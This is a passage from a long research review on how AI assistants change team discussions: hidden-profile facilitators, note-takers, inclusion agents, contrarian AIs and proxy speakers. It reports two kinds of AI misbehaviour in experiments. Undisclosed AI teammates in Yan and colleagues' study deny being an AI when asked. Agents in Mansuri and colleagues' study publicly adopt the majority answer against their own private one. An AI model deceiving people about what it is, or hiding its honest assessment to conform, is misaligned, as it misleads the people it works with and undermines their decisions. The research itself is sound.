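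An assistant with access to all of a company's files can find what one person knows only if somebody has put it in those files. If a nurse has noticed the wrong drug hanging by a bed and hasn't told anyone, an assistant that searches the patient's records will not find the error.

The partly informed Alex is closer to a colleague who knows something the others don't. Teams that worked with it mentioned 58% of the facts that only one member had, compared with 39% in teams without AI, and they discussed Alex's own facts at length. But sharing more facts didn't lead them to Gamma. All eight teams that chose correctly included a person who had favoured Gamma before the discussion, which suggests that the exchange of facts changed few minds.

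Zercher and colleagues looked for the reason in video recordings of the discussions. Teams were often more surprised when Alex mentioned a fact nobody else knew than when a human colleague did, and this led them to question it. The researchers think this was because nobody could confirm the fact. With the fully informed Alex, at least one person had read each fact it mentioned. Trust ratings were somewhat lower for the partly informed version (3.2 out of 5, compared with 3.5), and teams accepted its recommendation 41% of the time, compared with 79% for the fully informed one.

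The teams that rejected the partly informed Alex's recommendation were right to, because it was wrong. But they made too little use of its facts, which were correct and which they needed to identify Gamma. The experiment also can't show that the lack of confirmation caused the distrust, because the version of Alex with unconfirmed facts always gave bad advice as well, and it worked with two people while the other version worked with three. The University of Mannheim's *AI as a Team Member* (2026), a summary for businesses, calls confirmation the crux of the matter, but this comparison can't establish that.

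A team could find out what information an assistant has, and ask it for facts before asking for a recommendation. Zercher and colleagues didn't test whether either step would help, but both would make it easier to reject a bad recommendation and still use the facts behind it.

### Why did only one facilitator improve decisions?

One of the two facilitator experiments found a gain of 24 percentage points, and the other found a loss of 8. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about one time in a hundred, but the experiments differed in many ways.

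| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | Five | Three |
| First preferences | All for the same wrong city | One for each candidate |
| How to choose | Members weighed the facts themselves | Most exceptional ratings |
| Bonus for the right answer | No | Yes, if unanimous |
| Timing of messages | Every 90 seconds | When a score exceeded 70 |
| Devil's advocate | No | Yes |
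| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| Counted as correct | Majority vote | Unanimous vote |

All of these changed at once, so comparing the main results can't separate their effects. But the details of each experiment make some explanations more likely than others.

The newer model is probably not the main one. GPT-4o was good at getting people to share facts, but the groups still didn't choose better. Human facilitators with the same instructions did no better, and 30% of their groups chose Eldoron. These facilitators were untrained participants, so a skilled facilitator or a more capable model might have done better. But the instructions were mostly about collecting information, and many groups failed after they had collected enough of it.

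Group size is a similarly incomplete explanation. In a short meeting, five people will find it harder than three to share everything they know, but this doesn't explain why groups chose Myloria when the facts they had mentioned favoured Eldoron. Size could still matter if one person finds it harder to change four minds than two, but neither experiment varied the number of members, so neither can test this.

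There is better evidence that members' initial preferences matter. In Zercher and colleagues' experiment, teams without the fully informed Alex rarely chose the best pilot, Gamma, unless a member had favoured Gamma beforehand. There was a similar pattern among the students in the classic 1985 study. In the hiring experiment, every group had a member with reason to argue for A, the right candidate. If that member was quiet, a nudge could bring both A and someone to defend that choice into the discussion. In the cities experiment, a nudge could only bring in another person who had initially preferred Myloria.

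The scoring rule may have been just as important. Facilitators kept a tally in both experiments, but only members in the hiring experiment knew that the choice depended on it. People choosing a city could reasonably think that good transport mattered more than a little humidity. When Alsobay and colleagues tested their facts on other people beforehand, 17% of those people considered past complaints about noise a reason to rule a city out. Some groups that chose Myloria may therefore have weighed the facts differently without overlooking any.

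The evidence on the devil's advocate messages is weak. They reached 56% of participants with private facilitators and 76% of those with a shared one, but 26 groups answered correctly in each version. Nudges also reached far more people in the shared version, partly because everyone saw a nudge meant for one person. Summaries reached almost everyone in both versions, so they may have had most of the effect. But the system sent devil's advocate messages and nudges when a discussion seemed to need them, so comparing how many people received them can't show how much they helped.

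Neither study compared messages sent at fixed intervals with messages that waited for a suitable moment, because Córdova and colleagues did not test the first kind and Alsobay and colleagues did not test the second. Participants in the cities experiment found the AI more distracting than human facilitators, but its messages averaged 79 words, compared with 9 for the humans, so length may have bothered participants as much as timing.

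Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers counted. The cities experiment counted a group as correct if a majority chose the right answer, while the hiring experiment required a unanimous vote. The similar shares of groups that were correct without help, 31% and 33%, therefore don't show that the tasks were equally hard. About 90% of the groups in the cities experiment were unanimous, so a stricter count would change little there. In the hiring experiment, half of the groups without a facilitator were split. If two of the three members voted for A, the right answer, in most of those groups, the facilitators' advantage would shrink or vanish under a majority count. It would remain if few of the groups split that way. Córdova and colleagues' published results don't show which happened.

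The most likely explanation is that teams' mistakes were easier to correct in the hiring task, because at least one member always had reason to favour the right candidate and everyone knew how to recognise the right answer. Córdova and colleagues propose giving all members the same wrong first preference to see whether their facilitator still helps. Researchers could also test that facilitator on the cities task, with and without a scoring rule.

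### From strangers to colleagues

The groups in all three experiments, like most laboratory groups, met only once and had no manager in the room. It is hard to say in which direction this affects the results. Colleagues who know each other's expertise may not need an assistant to tell them whom to ask, but a junior employee who would have to contradict the boss may need more than a friendly nudge to speak up, and a public nudge could make things worse.

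Text chat also suited the facilitators because they had a complete record of who had written what and could post a message without talking over anyone. In a spoken meeting, an assistant has to transcribe several voices correctly and find a pause in which to speak. Zercher and colleagues' teams talked face to face, but Alex only answered typed questions, so their experiment doesn't show how an AI facilitator would handle a spoken meeting.

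A single meeting gives people little chance to learn when to rely on an assistant. Over several months, a team might notice that the assistant's summaries tend to leave out objections, or it might stop summarising for itself. Córdova and colleagues raise the second possibility as a risk, but they couldn't observe it in discussions that typically lasted under eight minutes.

The experiments may differ most from ordinary work in having a known right answer. The researchers wrote the facts, made sure they were true and gave each one to somebody who could read it out. At work, a fact may be out of date, or the person who has it may not realise that it matters. For example, an assistant can ask a quiet engineer about a supplier, but the engineer may not think to mention a late delivery last spring.

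## Who speaks in a meeting when an assistant is present?

The facilitators in the hidden-profile experiments drew quiet members into the discussion because their designers had instructed them to. An assistant may also change a conversation in ways nobody planned, even after people have stopped using it. So far, the evidence is better on which words and topics people pick up from an AI than on who talks more or less when one is present.

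### Borrowed words

Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, report two randomised experiments. In the first, 97 people on a US university campus used GPT-4o to answer five customer complaints. Each person was randomly assigned a version of the assistant instructed to write either warmly or formally. Participants then talked to a researcher for about five minutes about how a customer service team should handle complaints. The researcher didn't know which version they had used.

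People who have worked on the same complaints will share some vocabulary anyway, so Riedl and colleagues compared what each participant said with the words from that person's own session and with the words from a random session with the other version of the assistant. "Sorry", for example, came up in 35 sessions with the warm assistant and 3 with the formal one. Each time participants spoke, they used an average of 3.00 words from their own session and 2.79 from the other session. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02), but it is only about one extra word for every five times somebody spoke. They also estimate roughly one extra word per 20-word utterance, which is much higher and doesn't fit these averages.

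Everyone in this experiment used an AI, so the experiment shows that an assistant's style can carry over into speech, but not how people would have talked without one. The evidence that people also borrowed ideas is weaker. Before and after using the assistant, participants wrote down which strategies a team should adopt, and those who had used the same version did not end up with significantly more similar answers.

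In the second experiment, 69 people worked in 20 teams of three or four. Each team had 40 minutes on a video call to work out which arrangements of gems and symbols put a curse on a treasure chest. Every five to seven minutes they heard a clue from an "AI Puzzle Master", which was really a set of recordings that could not respond to what the team said. Half of the teams got useful clues and half got irrelevant or misleading ones. Within each half, some teams heard a human voice and others a synthetic one.

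After the AI gave a clue, teams became more likely to call the object it had mentioned by the name it had used. The share of mentions using that name rose by 6 percentage points, compared with objects the clue had left out. The rise was 15 points for teams that heard useful clues in a human voice, and about zero for teams that heard unhelpful clues in a synthetic voice. Teams also talked more about whatever the AI had just mentioned (regression coefficient 0.35, p < 0.001).

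Riedl and colleagues think this influence was mostly unconscious, partly because few participants trusted the AI and 77% did not see it as a team member. But people can deliberately test a hint from a source they distrust, and these teams knew the recordings were supposed to contain hints. The researchers concede that a printed instruction sheet would probably have had similar effects.

They also report effects on team spirit. Teams that heard unhelpful clues in a human voice rarely said "we", while teams that heard them in a synthetic voice seemed to unite against the AI. With only five teams in each condition, this is at most a hypothesis to test in a larger study.

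### How a remark becomes the topic

A group can end up focusing on what an assistant mentions without anyone deciding to. Suppose an assistant opens a project meeting by listing three risks. Everyone hears the list and knows the others have heard it too, so anyone can bring up one of those risks without explaining it. The first person to speak will probably pick one of the three, and the next will respond to that person. An engineer who is worried about a fourth risk has to change the subject and describe a problem that nobody else has in mind.

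The assistant's list has in effect become shared information, which groups tend to mention and repeat at the expense of what only one member knows. This can help a team catch a mistake that is on the list, but if the mistake is missing from it, the team may spend the meeting on other things. Some of the puzzle teams heard that a curse depended on the size of the gems, which was irrelevant, and any discussion of size left them less time to find the real pattern.

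An assistant that talks aloud also takes up meeting time. In a test of *Jarvis* (2026), a voice agent that joins group conversations without waiting for a question, 18 of 23 participants found its contributions helpful, and 5 thought it intervened too much. Participants who never used voice assistants rated their willingness to have it in their own meetings at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for those who used one at least monthly. These less willing people may be the ones who speak less if their team adopts such an agent anyway, but nobody has measured this.

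### A go-between for criticism

It is awkward to tell colleagues that they talk too much, and risky if one of them is the boss. People may find it easier to tell a machine. In *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (2025), participants said they answered honestly when an AI co-host asked them how a meeting was going.

*Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* (Houtti, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent called Emily, built with GPT-4o-mini. After a meeting, Emily asks each participant privately for feedback and offers to pass it on anonymously. Before the next meeting, it helps the recipients turn the feedback into a goal, such as letting others speak more, and then asks them to recall a time when they fell short of it. Psychologists call this the induced hypocrisy procedure, and it is meant to work because people who notice a gap between their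 values and their behaviour will want to close it.

In the laboratory, 28 people in seven groups of friends or colleagues each took part in two 25-minute meetings. They read only a short message from Emily before the first meeting and had the full conversation about goals before the second. Speaking time was more evenly balanced in the second meeting, but the difference was not significant in either statistical test (p = 0.11 and p = 0.15).

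Even if the change was real, Emily may not have caused it. The meeting without the full conversation always came first, so the groups may have warmed up by the second. Emily also gave everyone its own reminder to let others participate, so the colleagues' feedback may have added nothing. Participants still said that Emily had influenced them, and they rated the second meeting higher on four of five measures of quality.

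Houtti and colleagues then tried Emily for three weeks at a consulting firm with about 60 employees in New York and Delhi. Ten people completed the trial, and nine of them gave interviews. Their ratings of the meetings did not improve significantly. Only four gave feedback through Emily, compared with 20 of 28 people in the laboratory, and only one of the four offered real criticism.

The interviews suggest several reasons. The consultants went straight from one meeting to the next and hurried through the conversations with Emily. One began by telling it that the goal was to "get things done". Many meetings were quick check-ins about the day's work, where questions about inclusion seemed out of place. Junior staff liked the idea of criticising a manager without a confrontation, but senior staff thought people should learn to do this in person. Their view matters because senior people usually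 decide which tools a firm keeps.

Anonymity also caused problems, because people wanted to know how credible a criticism was and to ask its author what they meant. It may not have protected people much either, since most of the meetings had only two participants and a comment about one could only have come from the other.

Several participants also used Emily as a prompt to think about their own behaviour. One senior employee realised that they had overestimated for months how much a less experienced consultant understood, and decided to go back to the basics. Such a misunderstanding can lead to many mistakes, and this one came up without a colleague having to criticise anyone.

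### When the assistant takes notes

Many more people have encountered AI as a note-taker. In a July 2026 survey of 500 employed US adults, published by the California television station KEYT, 167 reported an AI note-taker in their meetings. These tools record and transcribe what people say, then send round a summary.

A record of the meeting may make people guarded, because an admission of a mistake that colleagues might have forgotten stays in a file that others can search. Or it may free people to take part, because nobody has to write the minutes and quieter members can be sure of getting credit for their ideas.

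People have some reason to be guarded when an AI note-taker is present. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) describes a scientist whose employer dismissed her during a recorded video call. The note-taker kept running after she left and later sent her the transcript, in which a colleague hoped that her replacement would be a "relatively strapping young man". In August 2026 she sued for discrimination. *AI notetakers are creating HR nightmares* (Stoller, 2026) reports that lawyers increasingly advise companies on such mishaps. The transcript may have exposed a real wrong, but other employees who hear about the case may become more careful about what they say near a note-taker, including about mistakes.

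There is little direct evidence that people hold back when an assistant is present. A consultant quoted in Korn Ferry's *Are You Recording This?* says that people feel "on guard" and think about who will read the transcript, but this is one adviser's impression. For *AutoMeet*, Baeuerle, Radyschevski and Pado (2025) surveyed 42 people in automotive development departments where they had demonstrated a note-taking tool based on GPT-4o. When asked for reasons against recording, four said that it inhibits open discussion and creative ideas. Most respondents would still accept recording if the company deleted the audio afterwards, but that doesn't mean they would speak as freely.

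Shadow AI Watch (2026) reports that 84% of respondents to a survey by Fellow.ai, which sells a note-taker, change how they speak when they know one is present. Fellow.ai describes this as people becoming more intentional, while Shadow AI Watch raises the concern that they soften their disagreement. The figure is consistent with either interpretation, because speaking more clearly for the transcript and softening disagreement are both changes in how someone speaks.

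The best evidence on records and candour comes from a setting without AI, the committee that sets US interest rates. In the early 1990s it began to release transcripts of its meetings after five years. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, compared members' language before and after the change. They found signs of a discipline effect, meaning that members prepare better when others can judge them later, and a conformity effect, meaning that they avoid standing out. The discipline effect seemed larger.

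Calomiris (2020) points out that the Federal Reserve's governors almost stopped voting against the majority after 1993. His figures imply 204 dissenting votes by governors from 1957 to 1993, and 4 from 1994 to 2013. But the presidents of the regional banks, who sat in the same meetings, kept dissenting, about 3.6 times a year compared with 4.6 before. So the transcripts alone can't explain why the governors nearly stopped. An AI note-taker may have a stronger effect than these transcripts, because the boss can read its summary the same afternoon.

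The main evidence that recording meetings frees people to speak comes from *Power Dynamics in Meetings*, a study by Hinds sponsored by the note-taking company Read AI. Hinds analysed 159,870 meetings in which the company's software was running. After adjusting for how many of each group were present, managers spoke only about 3% more than other staff, and women about 9% more than men. Hinds suggests that people monitor themselves when they know that software is capturing their words.

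However, the report includes no meetings without the software for comparison. Hinds says that the data cannot show whether AI caused the pattern, and that companies that buy these tools may already run their meetings more carefully. Read AI nevertheless announced that AI eliminates "lopsided conversations", and Stoller's article also presents the result as an effect of recording.

Another of the report's findings doesn't fit this explanation well. People in a conference room spoke more than five times as much as those who joined remotely, although the software was analysing these meetings too. Hinds replies that people in the room don't see the same reminders of the software. That may be true, but the data can't count against the theory if balanced meetings are taken as evidence that the AI works while unbalanced ones are explained by people failing to notice it.

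An AI note-taker should make it easier for whoever usually takes the minutes to join the discussion. Eight people in Baeuerle and colleagues' survey said it was hard to do both at once. Hinds's article for Katie Couric Media, *The Hidden "Taxes" Women Pay at Work*, says that the person taking minutes is often a woman.

People may also contribute less when an assistant takes notes, because they can read the summary later. *The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) examined 1,250 interviews that Anthropic's AI conducted with professionals about their use of AI. In one, a project lead at a software company said that colleagues were sometimes "less involved" because they could rely on the notes, and that some didn't join the call at all. In a survey by the software company Software Finder, reported by Tech.co, 29% of employees said they had used AI notes or summaries to avoid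 meetings.

This makes errors harder to catch because the notes contain errors of their own. The same project lead had seen the AI leave out tasks assigned in the meeting and invent others from passing remarks. Baeuerle and colleagues' tool transcribed "sintering", a manufacturing process, as "centering". Only people who were there and paying attention can correct the notes. People who skipped the meeting also had no chance to object to what the others decided.

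These are individual accounts. Van Nuenen and colleagues found the wider theme, that AI lets people appear to take part without paying attention, in only 9.4% of the interviews, and not all of those were about meetings.

There still seems to be no good experiment on whether an AI note-taker makes colleagues more or less candid. *MeetScript* (2023) had a useful design that randomly assigned teams to an ordinary Zoom call, one with a live transcript, or one with a more interactive transcript. But its purpose was to support participation in a group decision, a task that gives people little reason to worry about being recorded.

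For such an experiment, researchers could tell one member of each team about an error in the team's work, randomly choose which meetings have a note-taker, and ask the other members afterwards whether they had heard of the error. Speaking time would be a poor measure, because people can talk at length and still leave out their mistake. Recording the meetings that have no note-taker, to compare what people said, would defeat the purpose, because those meetings would then be recorded too.

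## Does an assistant make it easier or harder to disagree?

Someone who notices a mistake usually has to disagree with somebody to get it corrected. Dissent, which means openly disagreeing with the view a group is moving towards, is awkward even among equals, and it can be risky for someone whose boss holds that view. An AI assistant could express its own disagreement, argue for an outnumbered member, or raise a point that a member would rather not raise personally. Researchers have tried all three, and in two of the experiments some of the people the assistant was meant to help felt worse.

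### What dissent does in human groups

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, gave 135 groups of three a hidden profile about four job candidates. Groups whose members all began by favouring the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups whose members disagreed at the start found the best candidate significantly more often, even if no member had initially favoured that candidate, and more often still if one had.

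The divided groups discussed the candidates more intensively and dwelt somewhat less on shared information and facts that supported their preferences. If two members favour different wrong candidates, each has a reason to raise the weaknesses of the other's choice, and those may be the facts the group is missing.

A dissenter who can help without being right might not need to be human, although the members of those groups really did hold different views. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has studied whether such sincerity matters. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared a sincere dissenter with three versions of an appointed devil's advocate. People who faced the sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than those who faced any of the advocates. In related work, Nemeth found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of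 more arguments for the view they already held.

One explanation is that sincere dissenters risk their standing in the group and persist when others push back, while everyone knows that an assigned devil's advocate is playing a part. An assistant told to object is a devil's advocate, so these results are a reason to doubt that it can replace a sincere colleague. It may still be better than nobody if a team has no dissenter or has one who keeps quiet.

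### When the AI disagrees

Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, put AI members into online teams without telling the other members. In August and September 2025 they recruited 905 people to work in teams of three. Each team chatted by text for ten minutes about one of three tasks: inventing a film plot, deciding whom a self-driving car should save, or ranking twelve items by their usefulness after a plane crash in the winter woods. Some teams were entirely human, and in the others AI members took one or two of the three places. Everyone also did the task alone before and after the discussion.

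Some AI members were supportive. They praised ideas, asked what others thought and disagreed gently. Others were contrarian. They challenged suggestions and interrupted when the team was about to agree. Both kinds wrote casually, made spelling mistakes and denied being an AI if anyone asked. Participants could barely tell which members were AIs. When asked afterwards, they correctly identified 31% of the AI members and wrongly picked 28% of the human ones.

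Yan and colleagues used regression to compare teams of two people and one AI with all-human teams. With a contrarian AI, psychological safety was 0.671 standard deviations lower and discussion quality was 0.856 lower. With a supportive AI, discussion quality was 0.590 standard deviations higher and safety did not differ significantly. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person with a contrarian AI felt about as safe as someone at the 25th percentile of the all-human teams, and a typical discussion with a supportive AI was at about the 72nd percentile for quality.

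These coefficients apply only to the film plots, though, because the regression uses that task as its baseline and estimates separately how the effects differ in the other two. Adding each task's difference to the corresponding film-plot coefficient gives the effect for that task.

| Difference from all-human teams, in standard deviations | Film plot | Self-driving car | Survival ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
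| Psychological safety, contrarian AI | −0.67 | −0.07 | −0.31 |
| Psychological safety, supportive AI | +0.15 | +0.35 | 0.00 |
| Discussion quality, contrarian AI | −0.86 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Discussion quality, supportive AI | +0.59 | +0.66 | +0.73 |
| Individual improvement, contrarian AI | −0.03 | −0.02 | +0.85 |
| Individual improvement, supportive AI | +0.34 | +0.13 | +0.39 |

A supportive AI improved the rated quality of the discussion by a similar amount in all three tasks. A contrarian AI did much less harm outside the film task and hardly affected discussion quality in the survival task. But these differences between tasks are not statistically significant after correction for the many comparisons, so the harm may vary less than it appears to in the table.

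The experiment also probably makes dissent look worse than it is. The contrarian AI had instructions to be "blunt, abrupt, mildly dismissive" and to sometimes sound annoyed or indifferent, so its effect reflects both disagreement and rudeness. A teammate who politely asked for evidence might not have made anyone feel less safe.

The measure of discussion quality has a similar problem, because the AI's messages were part of the chats being scored. Two raters, who didn't know which teams included an AI, were instructed to give high marks when members built on each other's ideas and reached a well-reasoned consensus, and low marks when members dismissed ideas. A contrarian AI could therefore lower the score, and a supportive one could raise it, even if the humans behaved exactly as they would have without it.

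Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human–AI Collaboration*, looked more closely at who challenged ideas. Their 224 university students also invented film plots in 97 teams of three, some of which included undisclosed AI members that were either supportive or contrarian. Teams with a contrarian AI challenged ideas more, but the AI made most of the challenges. The students in those teams felt less safe and less satisfied, and their plots were no more creative. The study gives little sign that an AI's dissent encourages people to dissent.

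The contrarian AI seemed to help with the survival ranking, the only one of Yan and colleagues' tasks with an expert answer to compare against. People who had worked with the AI improved their own rankings by 0.85 standard deviations more than people in all-human teams. Yan and colleagues suggest that teams may give up some comfort in exchange for better analysis.

A simpler explanation is that the answer was in the AI's training data. The exercise is a classic of group training, and its expert ranking comes from a 1987 textbook, so a language model may well have been trained on it. People improved more with every combination of AI members than without any, and the contrarian AI's advantage over the supportive one was not statistically significant. An experiment on dissent would need a problem that couldn't have been in the model's training data.

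### When the AI takes a junior member's side

Participants in these two experiments mostly didn't know that the critic was a machine. People at work usually would, and this changes how much an objection hurts and how much attention it gets. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI that everyone could recognise as one, in groups where dissent had negative consequences.

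They recruited 96 people in South Korea and formed 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior", chosen at random. The groups had 20 minutes to choose a new team leader or a contractor by text chat. The instructions for seniors emphasised stability and led them to prefer the cautious option. Juniors read that they had to prove themselves with a bold decision, so they preferred the riskier one. The seniors would also decide afterwards whether the junior got a bonus. (In the end everyone received the same pay.)

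Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, an assistant based on GPT-4o posted a gentle counterargument after every eight messages, usually as a question. In the other half, it did the same, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own. Only the junior knew about this channel. The assistant's regular counterarguments were meant to hide the junior's contributions, because the seniors couldn't tell whether an objection it posted had come from a person.

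Lee and colleagues expected the private channel to make juniors feel safest. It did the opposite.

| Juniors' average ratings, from 1 to 7 | No AI | Counterarguments only | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The researchers estimate the drop in safety with relayed messages at 1.4 points, using a statistical model that accounts for each junior also having had a discussion without AI. The seniors' ratings barely changed.

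In interviews, seniors said they paid little attention to the AI. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," said one. Juniors lost nothing when the group ignored the assistant's own counterarguments, but when the assistant anonymously passed on a junior's opinion, the junior watched the group ignore that opinion and could not defend it without revealing whose it was. One junior had expected the AI's backing to win the opinion more recognition, and felt intimidated when it didn't.

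This explanation is plausible, but Lee and colleagues didn't test it, and the channel had other drawbacks. Juniors had to follow the public discussion while deciding what to tell the AI, then wait for its next turn. Some disliked how the AI rephrased what they said. Only 12 juniors used each version of the AI, too few to say much about how the versions differed. The 0.9-point gap in safety could easily be chance, given how much the ratings varied.

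With the counterarguments alone, juniors were more satisfied and felt less marginalised than without AI, although they didn't feel any safer. One said the AI's objections meant they were no longer the only one who stood out. An assistant may therefore help an outnumbered person by making disagreement seem normal, even if it doesn't persuade anyone.

It apparently persuaded few people, since about 80% of the groups' decisions matched what the seniors had preferred. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring each member to reply briefly to a counterargument before the group can vote. This would make objections harder to ignore, but a busy team could treat the replies as a formality.

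### When the AI speaks for somebody in the room

Shen, McMahan and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Say This for Me?*, tested a different kind of go-between. Their system, SecondVoice, is for people in the same room wearing mixed-reality headsets, which add virtual objects to the wearer's view. Everyone sees a virtual character called Bob sitting at the table. Someone who doesn't want to make a point aloud can have Bob make it.

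To make a point through Bob, a person privately chooses whether to question, challenge, agree or suggest, then picks a topic from the current discussion. The system offers three possible points, and the person selects one or asks for others. GPT-4o words the chosen point to fit the conversation. Bob waits for a pause of 1.2 seconds, raises his hand and speaks, without saying whose point it is. Unlike the seniors in Lee and colleagues' study, everybody knew that the points came from someone in the group.

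Sixteen students in four groups tried SecondVoice in one discussion and an anonymous text board in another. Eight said they had used SecondVoice for something they did not say aloud, compared with three for the board. The difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.0625). None of the 13 main questionnaire measures, which included safety and influence, differed reliably between the two.

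The recordings show that Bob spoke 13 times in the three groups with usable records. Four of these contributions led to related discussion within 20 seconds, and three of those discussions grew into longer exchanges among several people. When Bob raised a concern about drinking water in a shipwreck exercise, four people began calculating how much the group would need. The researchers saw nothing similar after any of the six posts on the text board. One participant explained that people can overlook a text but not somebody who is speaking.

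Nine of Bob's 13 contributions still led nowhere, and not all of them were dissent. One participant used Bob to repeat an opinion they had already given aloud, which could make it seem that two people held it. Bob also sometimes spoke too late. One participant said he would raise his hand after the group had decided.

Here too, a student felt ignored by proxy. The student, who had used Bob four times, noticed the others gradually stop treating Bob as a person, and felt uncomfortable because they were rejecting the student's own opinion. Another worried that someone else might take credit for a good idea. But Bob made it easier for one student to start speaking. That student let Bob introduce a point, saw the group take it up, and then joined in to develop it.

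Anonymity is also easy to lose in a small group. Most participants couldn't tell who was behind Bob's remarks, but one worked it out by noticing who wasn't talking. Colleagues who know each other's opinions would probably find this easier than students who have just met.

### Counting the objections nobody makes

All of these systems are meant to bring out dissent that people would otherwise keep to themselves, so it would help to know how much there is. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, measured this in groups of only AI agents. In August and September 2026, they gave groups of agents based on nine language models several tasks in which the important clues were spread across the group, including a hidden profile about hiring. In each round, an agent published its answer to the group. The researchers also asked it the same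 question separately, telling it that nobody in the group would see the reply.

They counted an agent as withholding dissent when its previous private answer differed from the majority's but it then published the majority's answer. According to their mathematical model, a group can recover from a wrong majority only if the rate of withholding stays below

critical rate = γ / (γ + a).

Here γ is how much more often agents who face disagreement move from a wrong answer to the right one than the other way round. The variable a is how often agents who publicly go along with the majority also adopt its answer privately. If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the critical rate is about 55%. When agents hold back more often than that, the few who have the right answer give it up faster than they can convince others.

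On three of the four sets of tasks, the further withholding rose above this rate, the less discussion helped. The pattern was unclear on the fourth. Telling agents to give their honest answer even if it contradicted everyone else reduced withholding, and telling them that the team valued agreement increased it.

Mansuri and colleagues warn that a model's private answer isn't necessarily what it believes. Their count also includes agents whose private answer had changed by the time they published the majority's answer, and the majority may have convinced some of them. A stricter count would include only cases in which the private and published answers from the same round differ.

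The method could also work for people. Before a vote, a team could ask each member privately which option they prefer, and compare the replies with what they said in the meeting. People might not trust the promise of privacy, particularly if the boss chose the software. But even if some hid their doubts, the team would learn that others who said yes have doubts, which it can't learn from the discussion.

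### Is cheap dissent worth having?

The argument for letting an assistant dissent is that dissent is useful and people do it too rarely. An assistant can object at every meeting without risking a promotion. The 2006 experiment suggests that objections can help even when they are wrong, as long as they make the group re-examine what it knows.

The main objection is that dissent works because someone sincerely holds the view. A colleague who disagrees sincerely will answer questions and come back to the point the next day. Speaking up is also unpleasant, so people tend to do it when they think something is really wrong, and others can take that into account.

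Suppose a third of a team's plans are bad, and a cautious colleague objects to 30% of the bad plans and 5% of the good ones. That colleague's objection raises the chance that a plan is bad from 33% to 75%. An assistant that objects after every eighth message objects to good and bad plans equally often, so its objection alone leaves the chance at 33%. The seniors in Lee and colleagues' study were therefore not unreasonable to give such objections little weight.

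But this argument applies only to the fact that the assistant objected, and what it said may still be worth knowing. If an assistant points out that a contract has no penalty for late delivery, the team can check the contract, whether or not the assistant cares about the outcome. The timing of an objection can also be somewhat informative if the assistant objects selectively, as Córdova and colleagues' facilitator did when a group agreed too quickly. An assistant's objection is therefore more useful when the team can check it than when the team has to rely on the assistant's judgement.

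An assistant may have no record that the wrong drug is by a patient's bed, but it can still ask whether anyone has doubts. The question could prompt the nurse who saw the drug to speak, and encouraging people to voice their own doubts may be the better use of an AI's dissent. The juniors felt less conspicuous when the AI objected, which is weak evidence for this view, but the students' contrarian AI did most of the challenging itself, which is weak evidence against it.

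The proxy experiment suggests a middle way, in which the group knows that a person made a point but not which person. Some of Bob's remarks got the attention that the juniors' relayed messages apparently lacked. However, Bob spoke aloud to a group of students with no seniors among them, so the experiments differ in much more than whether people knew the source. A better test would give groups the same objection and vary only whether they believe it comes from the assistant, an unnamed colleague or a named one. The task should have a right answer, so researchers can see whether the objection improved the decision.

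### Feeling safer and deciding better

There is little evidence so far on that last question. Lee and colleagues' tasks had no right answer. Yan and colleagues measured how much individuals improved but did not compare the decisions their teams reached. In Shen and colleagues' shipwreck exercise, the two groups using SecondVoice produced better rankings than their members had averaged beforehand, while the two using the text board produced worse ones. With only two groups using each tool, the difference could be due to chance.

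People can feel safer in a discussion without making better decisions. Yan and colleagues' supportive AI improved the rated quality of discussions, but people who had worked with it did not reliably do better on the task afterwards. In Lee and colleagues' study, junior participants liked having an AI that argued against the majority, even though the senior participants usually got what they wanted. If an assistant raises objections that everyone ignores, the group may become more confident that it has considered the alternatives, and a manager could later cite those objections as proof of an open debate.

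A drop in psychological safety matters even if the team makes a good decision, because people who feel brushed aside may not speak up next time. For example, a nurse who raises a concern through an assistant and gets no reply may not report the next mistake. The experiments couldn't measure this effect because the participants met only once.

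## What is lost or gained when people ask the assistant instead of a colleague?

People also find mistakes without openly disagreeing, such as when someone asks a colleague for help and the colleague notices that the question rests on a misunderstanding. If the person asks an AI assistant instead, the answer may come sooner and even be better, but the colleague never hears the question and so can't notice the misunderstanding.

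### What colleagues learn from a question

Suppose an analyst asks a colleague for the formula that converts a column of prices from dollars to euros. The colleague remembers a phone call in which the supplier mentioned switching to euros in March, and asks which prices these are. They turn out to be in euros already. The analyst didn't suspect a mistake, so would not have asked anyone to check.

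An AI assistant can question a premise too, but it wouldn't know about the phone call unless somebody had written it down.

The analyst also learns something about the supplier from the conversation, and perhaps picks up the habit of checking what a column contains before changing it. The conversation updates the team's transactive memory too. The analyst now knows whom to ask about suppliers, and the colleague knows that the analyst is working on prices and can pass on a warning the next time the terms change. If the analyst asks a private assistant instead, neither learns this about the other.

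How much a team loses depends on which questions people stop asking each other. Suppose members ask each other 500 questions a year, and ten of these reveal a mistake. If a random 80% of the questions go to an assistant instead, the team loses about eight of those ten chances to catch a mistake, unless the assistant catches some itself. The loss would be smaller if people kept the risky questions for colleagues, but people with a mistaken premise usually don't know they have one, and their question may look routine, as a request for a currency formula does.

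### A day at Procter & Gamble

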